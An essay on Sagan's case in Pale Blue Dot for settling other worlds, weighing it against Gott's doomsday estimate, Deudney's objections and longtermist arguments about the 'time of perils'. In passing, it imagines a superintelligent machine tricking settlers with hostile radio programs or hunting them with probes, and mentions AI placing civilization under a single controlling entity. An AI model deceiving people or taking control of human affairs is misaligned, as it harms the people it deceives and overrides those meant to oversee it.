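Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests how settlements could also protect humanity from a hostile program sent by radio. The program would need someone to receive it, and some settlers would refuse to listen. People might leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to keep part of humanity out of danger, and then cut off contact. Rendall admits that some messages would get past their controls and that a superintelligent machine might be good at tricking them. But if there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to hold out for humanity to survive.

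In chapter 22, Sagan describes hermit communities that steer a small asteroid or comet out of the Solar System, avoid the influence of other societies' ethics and technology, and perhaps try to disappear. He sets this in a time when people routinely move comets, which may be centuries away. That would be too late to help with the 1 in 6 existential risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred years.

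Readers who commented on Rendall's essay also objected that a machine doesn't need a receiver if it can send a killer probe, and a spacecraft can already get to Pluto in about ten years. Rendall replied that a machine would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. One reader answered that the same goes for the isolated Sentinelese islanders. A machine that would kill them to get every available resource would have the same reason to go to Pluto, while if it would leave hermits alone, some people might survive without leaving Earth. Rendall's argument therefore works best for a machine that is dangerous mainly through communications, or one that can't easily cross space, and it is hard to say how likely either is.

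### Bunkers, babies and the premium

Settlement also has to compete with refuges on Earth. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, notes in Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* that refuges here would be much cheaper than settling Mars and would protect people from some of the same threats. One of his readers argued that after a full nuclear exchange and a massive pandemic, Earth would still seem like paradise compared with Mars. Anyone who could kill everyone in the bunkers and submarines could probably send warheads to Mars as well.

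Sandberg answers that Mars has advantages. A spacecraft is a natural quarantine, communication delays slow the spread of dangerous information, and a surviving world could send help to a ruined one. The technology could also be useful on Earth, because sealed habitats that work on Mars would make excellent refuges here. But that weakens the case for going, since people could build the habitats on Earth without the expense of traveling to Mars. Sandberg concludes that space refuges are "not crazy" but may not be the best use of the money.

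A Martian refuge would also have to work, and Sagan is optimistic that it could. In chapter 19 he describes domes where settlers grow crops, recycle waste and make oxygen from water. They depend on supplies from the Earth at first, but he suggests that self-sufficiency might be within reach in a generation or two. Gottlieb, who defends colonizing Mars, lists some difficulties. Settlers will rely on machines for air, and whoever controls it will have great power over them. Nobody knows whether humans can reliably have children in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of the Earth's. Gottlieb proposes orbiting reproduction centres that spin to imitate the Earth's gravity. These may be technically possible, but they would add to the large machines the colony has to keep running without help. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith are more sceptical in *A City on Mars* (2023). They think too little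 is known about reproduction and closed ecosystems to start settling soon, and recommend doing the research and sorting out the law first.

These problems undermine Sagan's claim about cost. He says in chapter 21 that the insurance would not even require doubling the space budgets of the countries that already fly in space. But his examples are landings on near-Earth asteroids and bases on Mars, neither of which would survive long without the Earth. He presents the cost of these first steps as the cost of the insurance. A commenter on Rendall's essay fairly points out in his defence that a base could be useful before it was fully independent if its people could sit out a temporary disaster and then return to help rebuild. But such a base would be a kind of remote bunker, and bunkers on Earth are cheaper. A settlement offers no insurance against a permanent loss of the Earth until it can make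 everything it needs.

### New dangers from expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space could make extinction more likely, and asteroids are one of his main reasons. Founders Pledge summarises this argument and accepts some of it. An asteroid large enough to devastate an enemy on Earth would probably devastate the attacker too, but a government on Mars would be safe from the effects. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt, and its weaker gravity makes it easier to launch from. Settlers who mined and moved asteroids for a living would also routinely use the skills that Sagan wanted humanity to approach with such caution.

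Founders Pledge still doubts that anyone would choose asteroids as weapons. Defenders would still have the advantage of only needing to make the asteroid miss, and a society that could redirect large asteroids would probably have faster and more precise ways to attack. This is some reassurance about asteroids, but less about war by other means. Rendall replies to the broader concern about war that distance makes it difficult and usually pointless. He cites a theory that the Amazon helped keep the peace in South America by making war harder and giving states fewer reasons to fight. The same could well be true of settlements around different stars. But Sagan expects settlements within the Solar System to trade, talk and protect the Earth, which would give them more to quarrel about.

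Deudney's objection exposes a conflict between Sagan's two justifications. In chapter 18 Sagan wants humanity to unite politically before anyone learns to move asteroids, because one reckless government could kill billions. But he argues in chapter 21 that humanity should split into many proud, independent societies, because variety is safer. He might reconcile the two by having strong institutions come first and settlements afterwards. Those institutions would still have to govern how distant settlements used asteroids, including settlements that had deliberately cut off contact with everyone else, and he does not explain how they could.

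## The time of perils, the far future and longtermism

Sagan thinks humanity has little time to build better institutions. In chapter 21 he lists dangers that people have created for themselves and shows how long they took to notice some of them. Chemists invented CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s, but nobody discovered until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. With so many new technologies on the way, he thinks people will probably discover more such dangers, some perhaps worse.

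Sagan argues that the power to destroy the species and the power to leave the Earth came from the same technology and arrived together. He treats the present period as the one exception to the Great Demotions. If someone landed on the Earth at a random moment in its past or future, he writes, the chance of arriving in these few centuries would be less than 1 in 10 million. 450 years is one ten-millionth of the planet's 4.5 billion years, and including the Earth's future makes the fraction smaller. He concludes that "our leverage on the future is high just now."

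His figure shows how rare the period is in the life of the planet, but that rarity is no reason for people to be astonished to find themselves living in it, because births are not spread evenly through time. Scientific American estimates that roughly 117 billion people came before us. About 130 million babies are now born each year, so the past 40 years alone account for more than 4 percent of all births so far. The leverage comes from the two powers rather than from the period's rarity, because using either power could affect everyone who might live later.

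Sagan suggests that many planets may go through the same sequence. Life evolves, then intelligence, then science, and almost at once the new civilization is able to wreck its world. Some civilizations come safely through what he calls "the time of perils" by limiting what they allow themselves to do, while others perish. The survivors must then settle other worlds, because something large will eventually hit any planet. This is a conjecture from one example, the Earth, whose outcome is not yet known.

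### Gott's estimate and Sagan's reply

Sagan tests his belief that the present is special against an argument that it almost certainly isn't. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, starts from the Copernican principle, here the assumption that nothing is special about the moment at which someone observes a thing. The observer then has a 95 percent chance of seeing it in the middle 95 percent of its existence. That period starts when one-fortieth of its life is over and ends when one-fortieth remains, so the thing will last for between one thirty-ninth and 39 times its present age after the observation.

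*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. From this age, Gott (2007) estimates in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that humanity will last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. This agrees with the total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years that Gott (1993) derived for the species in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

Sagan gives the same upper limit of 8 million years but a lower limit of only 12 years. He says such odds, if valid, would be a cause for supreme concern, since nobody willingly boards an airplane with a 1 in 40 chance of crashing. But Gott's calculation from the age of the species can't produce a lower limit of 12 years.

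The 12 years probably come from counting births instead of years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out this version in *The Doomsday Argument*. If there have been 60 billion humans so far, the formula predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. At 130 million births a year, reaching the lower number would take about 12 years and reaching the higher one only about 18,000. A similar calculation in Scientific American gives 17,100 years. Sagan's range seems to combine the low end of the estimate based on births with the high end of the one based on years. The 12 years also depend on a steady birth rate, and Bostrom notes that a much smaller population could last for millions of years on the same number of births.

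Sagan's main objection applies whichever version he used. He finds it strange that anyone could learn so much about a species' future from its age alone. He points out that people also know they have recently become able to destroy themselves, which makes an early end more likely, and to settle other worlds, which makes a very long future more likely. He doesn't know which effect will be stronger. He concludes that humanity's short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculates and its long-term prospects, if it survives, are better.

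Bostrom argues that someone who belongs to a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't estimate its future from the thousands of years it has already stood. The physicist Carlton Caves goes further in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, arguing that Gott's rule follows from the Copernican principle only for people who don't know how old the thing is. Without knowing its age, they can't use the rule to predict anything.

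Gott defends the formula by citing its record. He applied it to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper came out, and by 2003 it had been right for about 94.5 percent of them. That is impressive, but his own example of Bill Clinton shows that more information can narrow the prediction. From Clinton's 127 days in office, the formula predicted between 3 and 4,953 more. When Gott added the US constitution's rules and the fates of earlier presidents, the range shrank to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott replies that nobody has such records for other intelligent species, so his formula may be the best available for humanity. But it is still better to take nuclear weapons into account than to ignore them, even if doing so doesn't produce a neat range.

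The blog Farnam Street also quotes him as saying that people like to think they live in a special epoch because it is more dramatic, and that the Copernican principle predicts that a person will live in a century with a high population, as most people do. This may explain why a typical person would be alive to see the invention of the hydrogen bomb, but it is no reason to think the bomb has left the chance of extinction unchanged.

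Sagan and Gott both argue for settling other worlds. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so by Gott's formula it would last between 10 months and 1,248 more years. He feared that it would end before anyone had settled another world, and in 2007 he proposed a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. However, according to Bostrom, Gott puts the chance that humans will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion, because if they did, people alive now would be improbably early in human history. If that estimate is right, the last part of Sagan's book is almost certainly wrong.

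### Could people give up technology instead?

At the start of chapter 22, Sagan asks whether his argument has too much Buck Rogers in it, and whether people could escape the dangers of technology by giving it up.

Sagan first considers a simple farming society with strict controls on new knowledge. He thinks that whoever enforced the controls would abuse their power and eventually provoke a rebellion. Envy and competition would also tempt people to bring back useful inventions, and the world would soon be where it is today. Going back to hunting and gathering would be harder still. The Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of people that way, and he sees no way to reduce the population that far without the sort of catastrophe the plan is meant to prevent. People have also forgotten most of the necessary skills. Both societies would be helpless when a large asteroid or comet arrived.

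The point about impacts is weaker than Sagan suggests. By his own figures, a body as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. If technology brings a serious chance of extinction within centuries, a society without it could be much safer for a very long time. His case depends on the harm people would suffer if they gave up technology and on the difficulty of making everyone continue to live without it, and he is convincing about both.

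But this is an argument against giving up technology wholesale, and people could give up particular technologies instead. Sagan supports doing so. He wants to postpone asteroid deflection, he mentions the worldwide ban on CFCs in his list of dangers, and he imagines civilizations surviving by setting limits. He adds that people need science to know what to limit, since the early warnings about dangerous technologies also come from scientists.

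### From the asteroids to the stars

Sagan then describes how people might spread outward, becoming less confident as he looks further ahead. He thinks it just possible that young readers will live to see the first steps on near-Earth asteroids and Mars. Spreading to the moons of the outer planets and the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would take many more generations.

Much later, people would reach the Oort Cloud, a swarm of perhaps a trillion comets that surrounds the Solar System and may extend halfway to the nearest star. They would use the comets' water for drinking, as a source of oxygen, and as a source of hydrogen to fuel fusion reactors, and move on when a comet ran out. Sagan admits that a less sympathetic observer might call this "sucking dry the resources of little world after little world". He compares this way of life to that of hunter-gatherers, who may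 have been fairly happy.

As the Sun drifts past other stars, its comets mingle with theirs, so settlers could reach another star's comets without a major interstellar voyage. Some might then travel inward to that star's planets. Others would think planets too dangerous and too easy for strangers to find, and would stay among the comets. Sagan also expects faster ships. He suggests that people might travel close to the speed of light within a few centuries, but adds that this may be hopelessly optimistic and that it could take millennia.

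Sagan doesn't expect future space travelers to be much like his readers. He thinks prostheses and genetic engineering will have altered their bodies, they will live much more closely with intelligent machines, and their institutions will have changed. He also expects them to be more prudent, which he calls "only a matter of natural selection". Selection is a reason to expect any survivors to be prudent, but it doesn't make survival more likely, just as the good health of centenarians doesn't show that most people will live to be 100.

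Toward the end of the chapter, Sagan asks whether the longing for safety that drives people outward will last. Their descendants might be content with the time the species has had and willingly let it end, or they might find better ambitions than filling an unlimited number of worlds. He says that within millions of years, and probably much sooner, they will have become something else. He then says he has spent many pages on "nearly unconstrained speculation" and returns to his own age. The case for settling Mars and the asteroids doesn't depend on reaching the comets or the stars, but Sagan again makes it in grand terms, calling the peopling of other worlds a sacred project on which survival depends.

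### What longtermists took from the book

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters have taken up Sagan's description of the danger more readily than his proposal to settle other worlds. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord quotes chapter 22, where Sagan says the danger arises because people "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord has much less faith in settlement than Sagan did. The astronomer Milan Ćirković is closer to Sagan. According to *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper on the time of perils, Ćirković argues that space colonization offers the only viable prospect of long-term survival.

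Longtermists also quote Sagan's 1983 essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, in which he counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He estimates some 500 trillion, assuming a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and a species that lasts ten million years. He concludes that extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. This is close to the central argument of longtermism, but chapters 21 and 22 of *Pale Blue Dot* contain no such calculation. In those chapters, Sagan appeals to the survival of the species without saying how much each future life is worth.

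Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He meant that if humanity survives the next few centuries, its most dangerous period, it could spread through the galaxy. Sagan's remark about leverage is very similar. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, doubts Parfit's claim in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He argues that one's own time is very unlikely to be the most influential of all the times at which people might live, so anyone who thinks it is needs strong evidence. His reasoning is much like Gott's, but he allows other evidence to count. Sagan can accept most of this, because he says only that present leverage is high, which could be true even if a later century has more.

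Peter Singer, a philosopher at Princeton, changed his mind in the other direction. In an essay that Common Dreams (2021) republished, he recalls writing in 2009 that astronomy shows that the human place in the universe is not particularly significant. An argument by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, made him reconsider. Karnofsky argued that if intelligent life is extremely rare, people on Earth may be deciding whether billions of stars will ever have inhabitants.

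### How much depends on the perils ending

Thorstad uses a simple model to ask how valuable it would be to reduce existential risk now. In the model, every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected number of future centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, that comes to five. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, it would rise only to six, because the next century would be as dangerous as ever.

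The gain would still be one century if the risk were 1 in 100 or 1 in 2. So believing that the world is in great danger doesn't make removing this century's danger more valuable, though most people would expect it to.

The result changes dramatically if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Anyone who gets through this century can then expect about 10,000 more, so removing a 1 in 6 chance of losing them is worth about 1,667 centuries. Thorstad's formula gives the following gains from removing this century's risk of 1 in 6, in expected centuries:

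| How long the perils last | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | Later risk 1 in 10,000 per century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 17 | 1,667 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1.2 |

A long time of perils weakens the argument nearly as much as an endless one. *High risk, low reward* compares such a period to facing a 20 percent chance of death every day. Someone who faces that risk for only a weekend should spend heavily on safety, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

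The overwhelming value of reducing risk therefore depends heavily on Sagan's idea that the perils will end soon, which Thorstad doubts. People think the present is dangerous because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that neither explains why it should or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. He considers greater unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people became part of a united world, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so he thinks it would take the danger at most 20 times as seriously. This seems to underrate unity, because a united world would also have less reason for arms races and wars, which cause some of the danger.

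Leopold Aschenbrenner, an economist by training, offers a more detailed reason for hope. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive existential risk toward zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for hope, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most people who worry about existential risk blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, and his example is asteroid deflection, the subject of Sagan's chapter 18. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, which they have not done so far.

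Artificial intelligence is another possible answer for longtermists. Bostrom has suggested that it could end the perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this aside as too large a question for one paper. Control by a single entity would be a strange way to fulfil Sagan's hopes, since he expected safety to come from many independent societies and warned that a controlling elite would abuse its power.

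A simpler reply is that longtermists don't have to be sure that the perils will end. If there is only a 1 percent chance that they end after this century and risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, removing this century's risk is worth about 18 centuries on average, even if the danger otherwise lasts forever. This reply is good as long as 1 percent is a reasonable figure, but the case it makes is much weaker than the one available to someone who is confident of a safe future.

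### The claims of the present

Singer worries about what people might do in the name of such a future. Following the writer Phil Torres, he warns that longtermist reasoning can make every present problem short of extinction seem almost insignificant, and can seem to justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He notes that Marx never contemplated the terror that Lenin and Stalin justified by his vision of communism. Singer doesn't accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities, and he recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people who are alive now or soon will be.

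He adds that helping people out of poverty and into school is as likely as almost anything else to move history in the right direction. He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to see why such help would do as much to prevent an engineered plague as work aimed at preventing one. That work would also pass his test, because it protects people alive today. *High risk, low reward* argues that if the risk is high and will stay high, money spent on people alive today may do more good than money spent on the distant future, though some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

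Sagan does not ask anyone to neglect the present. In chapter 21 he says that people must act within decades or even years, not centuries, to keep the Earth habitable. He adds that sending humans to other worlds costs so little each year that it "cannot seriously compete with urgent social agendas". This is hard to reconcile with chapter 16, where he weighs sending people to Mars against such needs and recommends delay.
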